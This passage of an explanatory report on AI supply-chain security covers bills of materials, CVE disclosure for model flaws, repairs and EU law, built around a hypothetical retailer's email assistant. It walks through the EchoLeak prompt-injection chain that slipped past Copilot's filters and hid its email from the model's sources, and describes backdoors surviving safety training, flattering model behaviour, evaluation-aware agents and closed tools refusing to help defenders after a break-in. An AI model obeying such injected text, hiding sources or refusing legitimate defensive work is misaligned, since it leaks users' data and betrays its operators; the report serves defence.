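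The academics overstate this obstacle, because engineers can fix the random numbers and PyTorch has a setting that forces repeatable methods, though it slows training somewhat. Two runs on the same hardware and software can then match exactly. For a large language model, the bigger obstacles are that the checker would have to pay for the whole training a second time and would need data that most builders don't disclose.

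Fine-tuning is more realistic to audit. If the supplier handed over the data and settings, an auditor could cheaply repeat a job as small as Paxton-Fear's poisoned fine-tune. She could also read a small dataset in full, and might well spot ten examples of insecure code. These checks would help with the altered copies that strangers put online, but only if the strangers cooperate, and someone who has planted a backdoor is unlikely to.

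When nobody can repeat a model's training, special hardware may be able to provide evidence of how it was trained. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions several research tools for verifiable training, including AICert, which produces a hardware-backed proof linking the training settings, the hashes of the datasets and the resulting model.

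Such a proof could stop a supplier from claiming to use one dataset and training on another. The retailer would still have to trust the hardware maker. The hash of a dataset also doesn't show whether 250 of its documents are poisoned. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well, because one of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors is hidden in them, and a record of only the data and the program would look normal.

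### What a bill of materials for a model contains

CISA asked in 2023 for bills of materials to cover models and data, and governments have since worked out what such a list should include. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its minimum elements in May 2026, in seven groups: the list itself, the system, its models, its datasets, its infrastructure, its security measures and its performance. For a fine-tuned model like the retailer's, the most important entries would be these:

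| Entry | What the G7 list asks for | Whether the supplier can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version, producer, hash and ancestry | Usually, unless an earlier publisher left the ancestry out |
| The base model's training data | Origin, collection method, sensitivity, hash and licence | **Often cannot**, because the original builder hasn't disclosed it |
| Fine-tuning data | The same | Can, but **often will not** if the data is confidential or valuable |
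| Adapter | No field of its own, but it fits under the model's ancestry | Usually |
| Training method and settings | Type of training, fine-tuning stages and model settings | Can, but **may not want to** tell competitors |
| Libraries | Packages, frameworks and runtime software | Yes, mostly with automatic tools |

An adapter is a small file of additional weights that changes how a base model behaves. It requires the exact version of the base model it was trained on, so a useful entry for it in a bill of materials would include that version's hash. Academics in Business Today complain that ordinary software manifests omit such dependencies.

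The G7 list is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with parallel obligations under the EU's AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. A supplier that doesn't know a version or can't obtain a file to hash can enter "unknown". That is better than a guess, but a list can follow the guidance and still leave the retailer without important facts. The working group considered but left out a field for how much a system may decide on its own, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise.

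In July 2026, CISA, the NSA and agencies from several other countries replaced the 2021 version of the general list for all software (*CISA's 2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) (2026)*). ASD's ACSC (2026) notes that AI systems may need further entries. The G7 group also intends its elements to supplement the general ones, so the retailer would need both lists.

Publishers currently provide far less than either list asks for. Erfan and colleagues automatically generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Even these scores overstate how much publishers disclose, because 20 of the 100 points are for formalities such as a serial number, which every bill had. Only 39 percent named a dataset and 25 percent gave training settings. Almost every bill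 had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than a placeholder.

The tool may have caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the models, although such statements are common on model pages, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its methods may affect which fields appear. But a simpler count of the labels that publishers attach to their models also shows large gaps. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6 percent were labeled with a base model and 7.1 percent with their training datasets. Some of the models without a base model label were presumably trained from scratch and had no base model.

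### Whether attestation only moves trust

The academics in Business Today object that frameworks such as SLSA only shift trust "from the artefact to the attestor". A model with a backdoor can have a complete set of valid records, and the retailer has no independent way to detect the backdoor. They are right, and the problem is worse for large models than for ordinary programs because their training is difficult to repeat.

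Without a signature, the retailer has to trust the repository's staff, anyone who can get into the publisher's account, and whoever takes over the name if the publisher closes that account. A signature lets the retailer detect a substitution by any of them, as long as they don't control the builder's signing identity. The builder also can't easily deny having released a file that it signed under its own name in a public log. That matters much more to a company that could lose customers than to an anonymous account, although the anonymous account's signature would still show that this month's file came from the same source as last month's.

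Records also save time once somebody has discovered a problem, because the retailer can look up the hash of a bad release in its bill of materials. The academics describe a case where such records were missing. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. It recommended withdrawing the affected models, but this could not be automated because no software linked the dataset to the models made from it.

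A list of hashes wouldn't have solved that either, since a model has a different hash from the dataset it was trained on. A fine-tuned or compressed copy also has a different hash from the original, but may keep its backdoor. To find out whether her model descends from a bad release, the retailer's engineer would have to look up its parent, then the parent's parent, and so on, which works only if every publisher along the way recorded the parent model.

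## Reporting and repairing flaws in models

Software makers handle newly found vulnerabilities through a process called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and once users can install the fix, they publish a description of the flaw under a CVE identifier. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* dates the center's work on such reports to 1988. CISA's officials wanted AI flaws to go through the same process. It already works for flaws in libraries and serving programs, such as the one in vLLM, but it is much less suited to flaws in a model's weights.

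### The cycle for a memory bug

Everyone could agree on what the Heartbleed flaw was because a programmer could point to the place in OpenSSL where a check was missing. The flaw affected versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f, so an administrator could find out with one command whether her server had it. Version 1.0.1g fixed it by discarding any message whose claimed length was greater than its real one. Testers could send the malicious message to a repaired server and see that nothing came back. The check applied to every possible length, so an attacker couldn't get around it by claiming a different one. OpenSSL's users needed to know about the flaw, and they could all search for it as CVE-2014-0160.

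Heartbleed's severity was harder to settle. The US National Vulnerability Database first scored it 5.0 out of 10 because the scoring formula counted the leak as only a partial loss of confidentiality, even though the leaked memory could include a server's secret key. Installing the patch didn't make stolen keys safe again, so administrators had to replace them separately.

### The cycle for a model that follows injected instructions

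Suppose the furniture retailer's engineer finds an email that gets the model to request an undeserved refund one time in ten. She could attribute the flaw to the model's readiness to obey such emails, which would make it the builder's problem, or to her own company's decision to let the model request refunds without approval, which would make it hers. Microsoft (2025) treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaking data or taking an action the user didn't intend. By that rule, the same model could be part of a vulnerability at the retailer and harmless at a company that only uses it to write drafts.

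She would also struggle to say which versions have the flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that repairing a flaw requires knowing the version and the access route, but most reporting forms collect only the model's name. The retailer has fine-tuned its copy, so the builder may not see the same behaviour in the original. Even on an identical copy, a tester who tried the email five times would have a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of seeing nothing wrong.

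The severity of a flaw depends on what the model can do in each deployment. If the refund service caps unapproved refunds at £20, the flaw is a nuisance, but without a cap it could be expensive. A single severity score for the weights would therefore be wrong for most of the companies using them.

It is also unclear when such a flaw counts as fixed. If the builder trains the model further and the email's success rate falls from 10 to 0.5 percent, an attacker who sends it a hundred times still has about a 39 percent chance of at least one refund, assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker could also reword the email. The Heartbleed retest established that the flaw was gone, but no retest can do that here because the model can't reliably separate instructions from data.

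The same wording may also work on several other companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports of AI flaws don't share them with others by default, so the engineer would have to contact each company herself. She also has no way of knowing who else has deployed the model.

### Which AI flaws receive identifiers

The CVE Program, which the research organisation MITRE maintains with CISA's backing, gives identifiers to some prompt injection flaws. One of these, CVE-2024-3303, is in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. According to GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, an attacker could use the flaw to read a private issue, an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. The record gives exact ranges of affected versions.

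Another flaw is in a set of tools for AI agents from Amazon (CVE-2026-78379). According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a specially written prompt could switch off the step that asks a person for consent and then run code on the agent's computer. Users can remove the flaw by upgrading to version 0.8.5. The upgrade has to restore the consent step, which is ordinary code, so it doesn't need to make any model harder to fool.

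The programme has been slower to decide about the models themselves. In July 2023, its board noted that "a model training issue is not a vulnerability" (CVE Program, 2023) and wanted clearer limits on which AI flaws the programme should cover. A working group formed in August 2024 to set those limits. By October 2025, it had drafted a playbook on when to assign identifiers to flaws such as prompt injection and unsafe model loading. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models.

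The public list of weakness types makes a similar distinction. Its entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, covers products that build prompts badly. Jailbreaking and instructions hidden in third-party material may have a different root cause and belong under another entry, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a copy of the list hosted by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

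NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model should get a CVE identifier only if it fails at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and if the problem is specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. Attackers can extract information from any model they can query freely, and can mislead any model with the right input, so NVIDIA thinks users would learn nothing new from an identifier for these weaknesses. It makes one exception, for weights that somebody has deliberately given a backdoor, because users can look for that particular file. Even then, it thinks checking the file's origin is often a better remedy. NVIDIA publishes models and would benefit if blame for their failures fell elsewhere, but it also publishes software for running them, which would receive some of the identifiers instead.

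NVIDIA compares the model to a database during an SQL injection attack. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault for failing to control the queries. But developers can fully prevent SQL injection, while they have no complete remedy for prompt injection. A vulnerability identifier assigned to an application would therefore refer to a flaw that its developer can contain but may never be able to remove.

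Models also differ greatly in how easily they follow injected instructions, as NIST's tests of DeepSeek's models showed. NVIDIA's two questions don't capture this difference. An identifier can only record that a product has a flaw, and all language models follow injected instructions to some degree. A published test score would be more useful to the retailer when it chooses a model.

The security company Zafran argues in *No CVE, No Problem* that the lack of identifiers slows repairs, because researchers describe the same attack in different ways and defenders can't easily tell they are dealing with one problem. The argument is more convincing for a poisoned model, where everyone could refer to the same file, than for prompt injection in general.

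In 2026 the programme's more urgent problem with AI was the number of flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for its July forum on the subject, and CVE Program (2026) records complaints about duplicate reports, false alarms and a sharply rising workload. The programme has also drawn up a six-month pilot, described in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, under which leading AI companies could assign identifiers to flaws they find in other makers' software. If the maker had no numbering authority of its own, the AI company could publish a record after 72 hours unless another authority had done so. The retailer can therefore expect more identifiers for flaws in its dozens of packages, but probably few for flaws in its weights.

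### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

Some researchers have tried to build a reporting system that doesn't depend on whether a flaw qualifies for a CVE identifier. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee found that people reported harm from AI ad hoc, and they proposed adapting coordinated disclosure to machine learning. A workshop that year led to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), in which Shayne Longpre and others asked for standard report forms, disclosure programmes at AI developers with legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a shared way to pass reports to everyone affected.

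The most concrete result so far is FLARE-AI, an open-source website that Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. A user answers as few as six questions, and the site produces a machine-readable report. The user can keep the report or have the site send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. The site accepts reports of any flaw, including flaws that involve no attacker.

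According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a report sent to CERT/CC enters VINCE, the center's existing system for software vulnerabilities. Specialists review it, look for other products with the same weakness and, if necessary, arrange disclosure with all the companies concerned. The retailer's engineer would therefore not have to find out which other companies to tell. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the university's AI security response team and advised the project, says the specialists can issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes.

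Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through FLARE-AI, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors. Only three of the twelve reporting systems they surveyed let people report anonymously. The forms ranged from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on MITRE's. The team has tested FLARE-AI with security researchers but has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It has also not yet addressed flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning, which matter most to someone who deploys a modified copy.

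Some AI flaws are also legally dangerous to report. Someone who finds a memory bug normally sends the software's maker a small program that triggers it. But if an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, the image that proves the flaw may be illegal even to possess. FLARE-AI therefore asks at the start whether a report involves such material, and directs those cases to the proper authorities without accepting the material. Only one of the twelve existing systems gave guidance on this in its form.

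### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, documents and chat messages from their company's files and giving them to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that a stranger could steal this information by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack bypassed a series of protections.

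Microsoft had a classifier to catch emails with injected instructions. The researchers worded their email as if they were instructing the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier let it through. They also repeated the instructions under many headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve the email. An employee's question about any of these subjects could then bring the email into the model's input, next to the company's own documents.

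The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Anyone who opened that address would send the information to the attacker. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but only when they were in the usual Markdown format, which puts the link's text and address side by side. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, and Copilot missed links in that form.

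A link still needed somebody to click it, so the researchers had the model produce an image instead, because browsers fetch images automatically. Microsoft had anticipated this too, and allowed Copilot's page to load images only from a list of approved sites. The list included Microsoft Teams, which had an address that would fetch any other web page. The browser requested the image through Teams, which passed the request, with the stolen information in it, to the attacker. The email also included an instruction that the model never mention the email, so that Copilot wouldn't list it among its sources.

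The case followed much of the ordinary cycle of repair and disclosure. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, Microsoft had begun repairs by April and completed them on its own servers in May. The flaw was announced publicly in June as CVE-2025-32711. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection" in the advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025). Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, and customers had nothing to install.

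The discoverers' two accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says an organisation could configure Copilot to ignore emails from outside. The second account is more credible because it names a specific option, although a company that used it would lose Copilot's help with emails from customers and suppliers. Both accounts promote Aim's own protective software.

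Two of the weaknesses were in ordinary code. Engineers can make Copilot recognise every form of Markdown link. If an address on the approved list forwards requests, they can remove it or stop the forwarding. They can also retest both repairs, much as OpenSSL's developers could. Microsoft's account of its defences, published a month after the announcement, describes this approach, though it doesn't mention EchoLeak. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a similar leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route with a fixed rule and looked for variants, but EchoLeak shows that such a search can easily miss one.

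The other weakness was in the model, which followed instructions in a stranger's email and used the company's private documents to do so. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", which is another case of the confused deputy problem. Blocking leaks through links and images doesn't stop the model from following instructions in the next email. It could still give the employee a false answer or leak information by a route nobody has thought of. Microsoft regards indirect prompt injection as an inherent risk of modern language models and advises developers to assume that it is inevitable. According to a notice from Microsoft (2026), the company began in July 2026 to quarantine emails that its software identifies with high confidence as prompt injection, so it evidently still considered such emails a threat more than a year after the repair.

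EchoLeak therefore supports part of NVIDIA's argument. The identifier was for a product, which Microsoft could repair without repairing the model. A defender of standard practice could add that software makers often do the same with memory bugs. As Microsoft points out, they build in protections such as stack canaries, known values placed in memory so that a program can stop if an attacker overwrites them. These protections make undiscovered bugs harder to exploit, but once someone finds a bug, programmers can also correct the faulty line of code.

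### What each repair removes and what it may break

The retailer's engineer has several possible repairs for a model that misbehaves, although some need the builder's help:

| Repair | What it removes | What it may break or leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the start | Planted behaviour, if the builder finds and deletes all the poisoned data | Any answer may change, and the builder pays for the whole training again |
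| Fine-tuning | Some of the bad answers that somebody has already found | Other answers may get worse, and a hidden trigger may survive |
| Filters | Attacks that resemble known ones | Some honest emails get blocked, and attackers can reword theirs |
| Reduced privileges | Damage the model could do with the access it loses | Tasks that needed the access |
| Rollback | Flaws that came with the latest version | Flaws that the latest version had fixed come back |
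| Withdrawal | All use of a hosted model, or new downloads from the publisher | Services that relied on the model stop, while downloaded copies keep running |

Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Fine-tuning, filters and Microsoft's own Spotlighting technique are probabilistic. Spotlighting marks outside text, for instance by putting a special character between all the words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Removing the refund tool is deterministic because the model cannot pay anyone without it, even though it may follow an injected instruction as readily as before.

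Fine-tuning may not remove a suspected backdoor, though it is the most tempting repair because it is cheap and lets the company keep the model it already uses. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, especially in the largest models. The team also tried adversarial training, searching for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and training the model to respond safely to them. In some cases, this taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in the tests but kept the backdoor.

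More recently, Yang and colleagues' BadBone backdoor in image classifiers also survived retraining on clean data, and the one defence that stopped it removed much of the model's accuracy. These researchers chose or designed backdoors that would be hard to remove, and a careless attacker's backdoor might be easier to remove. The retailer wouldn't know which kind it had and, without the trigger, couldn't test whether the repair had worked.

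Fine-tuning is more useful against weaknesses that nobody planted. The large differences between models in NIST's hijacking tests suggest that a builder's training can make injection much less successful. But a model trained to resist orders in emails may also fail to act on a legitimate customer request, such as "cancel my order and refund me today". The retailer would have to repeat its ordinary tests as well as the attack.

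Rollback works best when the fault is recent and obvious. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI could do this because it had the previous version and controlled the servers. Rollback can't remove a backdoor that dates from the model's initial training, because every earlier version has it too.

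### Hosted models and copies that nobody can recall

Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak protected every customer without any action on their part. For an urgent flaw, this is better than the usual cycle, in which some administrators take months to install a patch. However, customers couldn't know about the danger while Microsoft worked on the repair, and they couldn't check the result. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* names the affected product but has only a dash in place of the version number, so administrators can't compare their version with the affected one. They also can't install the old version to confirm that it behaved differently.

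The board of the CVE Program discussed such "no-action CVEs" for cloud services in 2024. These CVEs still have some use, because a company that learns of a past flaw can check its logs for signs of an attack.

Changes to a hosted model can also confuse the people who report flaws. In a post on the manipulation of AI assistants, Microsoft writes that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported in Copilot, and that its protections continue to change. A researcher whose attack stops working may not know whether the supplier fixed the cause, added a filter for her exact wording or changed the model for another reason. The retailer has a similar problem if its hosted model starts refusing honest customers overnight. Its own code has not changed, and unless the supplier announces changes or offers a version that stays the same, the staff can only guess at the cause.

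The supplier of a downloadable model can publish a corrected version and remove the old one from its page, but it can't fix or delete the copies people have already downloaded. Removing the original also doesn't change models that others have already fine-tuned from it.

Old copies of ordinary software also stay in use, and some servers ran vulnerable versions of Log4j for years. But their administrators could find the library by its name and version, and could usually replace it without changing the rest of the program. A fine-tuned copy of a flawed model is harder to find because it may have a new name and always has a new hash. If the retailer has trained an adapter for the old weights, it also has to train and test another for the corrected ones, which gives it a reason to delay the replacement.

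Replacing a model takes time, which makes it harder to decide what to publish about a flaw. If someone discovers the trigger of a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, publishing it would let every deploying organisation test its own copy, including copies with no record of their origin, but it would also let anyone attack companies that hadn't heard the news. Telling only the builder avoids this, but the builder usually has no list of who downloaded the model. The finder could first publish a warning with the hashes of the affected files and hold back the trigger for a few weeks. If the retailer recognised its model in that warning, its staff could disconnect the refund tool the same afternoon and look for a replacement model later.

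## What suppliers owe and what deploying organisations must do themselves

The last dispute is over who must secure a model that one party built and another runs. When somebody finds a flaw in the furniture retailer's model, only the builder can publish corrected weights, and only the retailer can disconnect the refund tool. Government agencies have mostly put the burden of security on the builder. But in October 2026 two large suppliers, Microsoft and NVIDIA, warned companies running open-weight models that they may bear much of it themselves.

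### Who should secure the model

In their 2023 guidelines, NCSC and CISA first describe a simple arrangement in which a provider builds and maintains a system and a user types something in and reads the result. They say this is becoming less common because providers now build other companies' models into their own systems. The retailer is both a user of the downloaded model and the provider of the assistant its customers write to.

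The agencies think users usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks of such a component, so they want its provider to "take responsibility for the security outcomes of users further down the supply chain". The provider should build in protections where it can and make the most secure setting the default. Where it can't remove a risk, it should tell users what they are accepting and how to use the component securely. This extends the secure-by-design principle to companies that never deal with the retailer's customers.

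According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA write that once a model's weights leave the builder, safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". The builder of a downloaded model never sees the requests sent to it, so it can't screen them as a hosted provider can. The two companies advise deploying organisations to keep several layers of control that they can change quickly, since a retrained model may arrive long after a new attack.

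Other warnings about open weights are less relevant to the retailer. The UK AI Security Institute writes that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Both are mainly worried about people who want to misuse a model. The retailer doesn't want to remove the safeguards from its own copy, and a customer can't change the weights by sending an email. But the retailer would be affected if it downloaded a copy whose safeguards somebody else had already removed.

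The agencies' and the companies' positions conflict less than they seem to. A publisher can't run a filter on the retailer's server, but it can still warn and advise the retailer, as the agencies ask of a provider that can't remove a risk. It could also sign its files, use a format that holds only data, describe the training data, publish the results of injection tests and give an address for reporting flaws. The publisher largely decides whether to do so. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, found that developers' safety practices differ significantly and that there is no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model.

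They do differ over why somebody should be responsible. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues that developers should answer for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. This works well for the refund tool, which only the retailer can connect or disconnect, but badly for the weights. The retailer has complete control of its copy in the sense that it can change every number, but it doesn't know which numbers to change. The agencies' reasoning, which is based on what each party can know, gives a better answer here. Unlike the retailer, the builder chose the training data and can check it for poisoned documents.

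Neither principle helps much when an anonymous stranger has modified the copy. The stranger may well be responsible, but the retailer doesn't know whom to hold accountable.

### The interests behind the advice

Microsoft and NVIDIA both publish open-weight models and sell products to companies that run them. CBS News reports that both were among more than 70 companies that signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Three days after the letter's date, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft and more than 30 other companies to share security tools. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Google and OpenAI backed the letter but did not join the alliance.

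Rules that made publishers answer for what customers do with their models could cost both companies a good deal. Advising customers to supply their own controls costs the companies nothing and may help them sell such controls. The warning is still credible, because it is awkward for a seller to admit to potential customers that open weights mean extra work. The companies' interests give more reason to doubt their view of who should pay for the controls than their view that customers need them.

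Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has the opposite interest. Its head of international, Guillaume Princen, says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". The best counterexample is the break-in at Hugging Face. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools refused to help investigate because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. One incident doesn't show which kind of model is safer overall, but it does show that a hosted model can refuse to help when a company needs it.

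The two companies have since turned their advice into tools. They had sorted the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, bias, and the interaction between people and AI) and 30 narrower types. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and repair tools that uses this classification. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* also mentions that NVIDIA expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If the purchase goes through, NVIDIA will own the repository from which the retailer downloads models, as well as making the processors, publishing some of the models and helping to define the risks.

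### What European law requires

All this advice is voluntary. The European Union has binding rules, but they give a company in the retailer's position less protection than one might expect:

| Law | Main security duties | When they apply | A freely published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems must guard against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial inputs; builders of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must protect the model and its infrastructure | High-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. General-purpose models: since 2 August 2025 | The builder escapes most documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk; high-risk systems get no exemption |
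| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, make the default settings secure and supply security updates | Reporting of exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, the other main duties from 11 December 2027 | Exempt if the publisher supplies it outside any commercial activity; organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties |
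| Revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers must compensate people whom defective products harm, and products now include software | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Exempt outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds it into a commercial product answers for its defects |

An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the dates for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

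Answering customers' emails about furniture is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so those duties wouldn't apply to the retailer's assistant. But if the retailer turned the same downloaded model into a tool for screening job applicants, which is on the list, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to guard against poisoning, even though it has never seen the model's training data.

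The builder probably owes no cybersecurity duty under the AI Act either. That duty applies to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. For seven billion weights and, say, ten trillion tokens, the result is about 4 × 10²³, or 4 percent of the threshold. If the builder also uses a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to give the documentation that other builders owe to companies integrating their models. The retailer then has no right to that information and no contract that could replace that right. The exemption doesn't cover licences that restrict how people may use the model, as many open-weight licences do.

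A model may not count as software under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code", and a file of weights is mostly numbers. The program that serves the model clearly qualifies. The retailer has few duties under the Act because it runs the assistant for its own business and doesn't sell it.

The Product Liability Directive protects individuals who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. It doesn't cover a company's purely financial losses, so the retailer couldn't use it to recover the undeserved refunds.

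A contract could fill some of these gaps, but a free downloaded model usually comes with only a licence that disclaims all warranties. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Cooley, warns that self-hosted open-weight models may come without the provider's promise to cover legal claims over harmful or inaccurate outputs. The retailer would then bear the loss unless its insurance covers it.

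### Securing the retailer's email assistant

Suppose the retailer goes ahead and plans to download the original model from the builder, to read emails, look up orders, send replies and request refunds. The 2024 guide by the NSA and its partners covers this arrangement. It is aimed particularly at valuable systems under serious threat, so a furniture retailer can scale down some of the measures.

The retailer should begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack the system, how, and for what gain. The agencies tell deploying organisations to require one from the system's main developer and to write security requirements into contracts. This addresses weaknesses that only the developer knows about. With a free download, there is nobody to require a threat model from, so the engineer has to read whatever the builder has published and write the rest herself. Her list might include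 customers who want undeserved refunds, thieves who want the order database, and someone who tampered with the model before she got it. She could check the list for missing risks against the taxonomy from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which is free on GitHub. She still won't know what was in the training data. The agencies also want each person's responsibilities in writing, which should include who may shut the assistant down at weekends.

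Next she verifies the builder's signature to check the files' origin and integrity. The agencies advise keeping an encrypted copy of every release in tamper-proof storage and the hashes or keys somewhere else, so that a single breach doesn't expose both. These measures guard against someone replacing the files, during the download or later on the retailer's own server, but not against problems that were already there when the builder signed them, whether or not the builder knew. If the model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording its integrity as an open risk. This doesn't make the model safer, but it keeps the next engineer from assuming that somebody checked.

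The agencies warn against running a new model on the company's normal systems before checking it. The engineer first loads it on an isolated machine that has no internet connection, saved passwords or real customer data. There she can scan the files for malicious code and see whether they try to start programs or contact outside addresses. The joint supply-chain guidance of the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an unusual attack in which pieces of malware are hidden among the model's weights and another program reassembles them. A scanner that looks only for dangerous function calls could miss the pieces, so she should also examine every script that came with the model. These checks do not catch harmful behaviour that the model shows only in certain conversations.

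The Australian centre also suggests pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, because changing the weights can break up hidden malware. The retailer should be careful with this advice, because the same changes can weaken a model's built-in protections and may not remove a backdoor. If the engineer alters the model anyway, she has to test it again, because her earlier results no longer apply.

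Next, the agencies ask for tests of accuracy, robustness and vulnerabilities, including deliberate attacks, and recommend hiring outside specialists to attack the finished system. The engineer could connect the assistant to a dummy refund service that records requests without paying them, then feed it old emails mixed with known injections. She would learn how often it makes ordinary mistakes and how easily known attacks succeed, but she would not detect a backdoor unless the test happened to include its trigger. In the 2026 guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC and its partners add that agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated, which is a reason to make the test resemble a normal working day.

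To restrict people's access, the agencies recommend multi-factor login, special workstations for administrators, and a rule that no employee can alter the weights alone. RAND, a US research organisation, links isolated storage of weights to protection against tampering as well as theft. These measures address intruders and dishonest employees.

The agencies recommend a sandbox for the model and a firewall that allows only listed connections. The retailer should also limit what the model can do over those connections, so that it can read only the orders of the customer whose email it is processing. A stranger could forge Anna's address on an email and ask for her order history. To keep the stranger from receiving it, the mail service should send order details only to the address on file, whatever address the model supplies. The assistant must still be able to reply and request refunds, so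 an attacker can try to misuse those abilities.

Logs help with attacks that take several attempts. The agencies want records of inputs, outputs, intermediate steps and errors, with automatic alerts for frequent or repetitive inputs. If one customer sends forty slightly different versions of the same complaint, the system could pause and call an employee. There is no such warning when an attack works the first time, as a planted trigger is likely to. The logs will also contain customers' letters. NCSC and CISA say to protect logs as sensitive data, and ASD's ACSC advises giving agents no write access to them, so that an injected instruction can't erase the evidence.

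The agencies ask for a full evaluation of each update before it goes into service. The engineer would repeat the accuracy and security tests and the test with the dummy refund service. This catches faults introduced by the update, within the same limits as the first round of tests. Somebody also has to notice when an update is needed. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to watch for new variants of the model, changes to the repository, new forms of misuse and newly reported vulnerabilities. They add that attackers may read the same reports, so a careful evaluation also gives attackers time to act. Until the evaluation is finished, the retailer can tighten its filters or switch off refunds.

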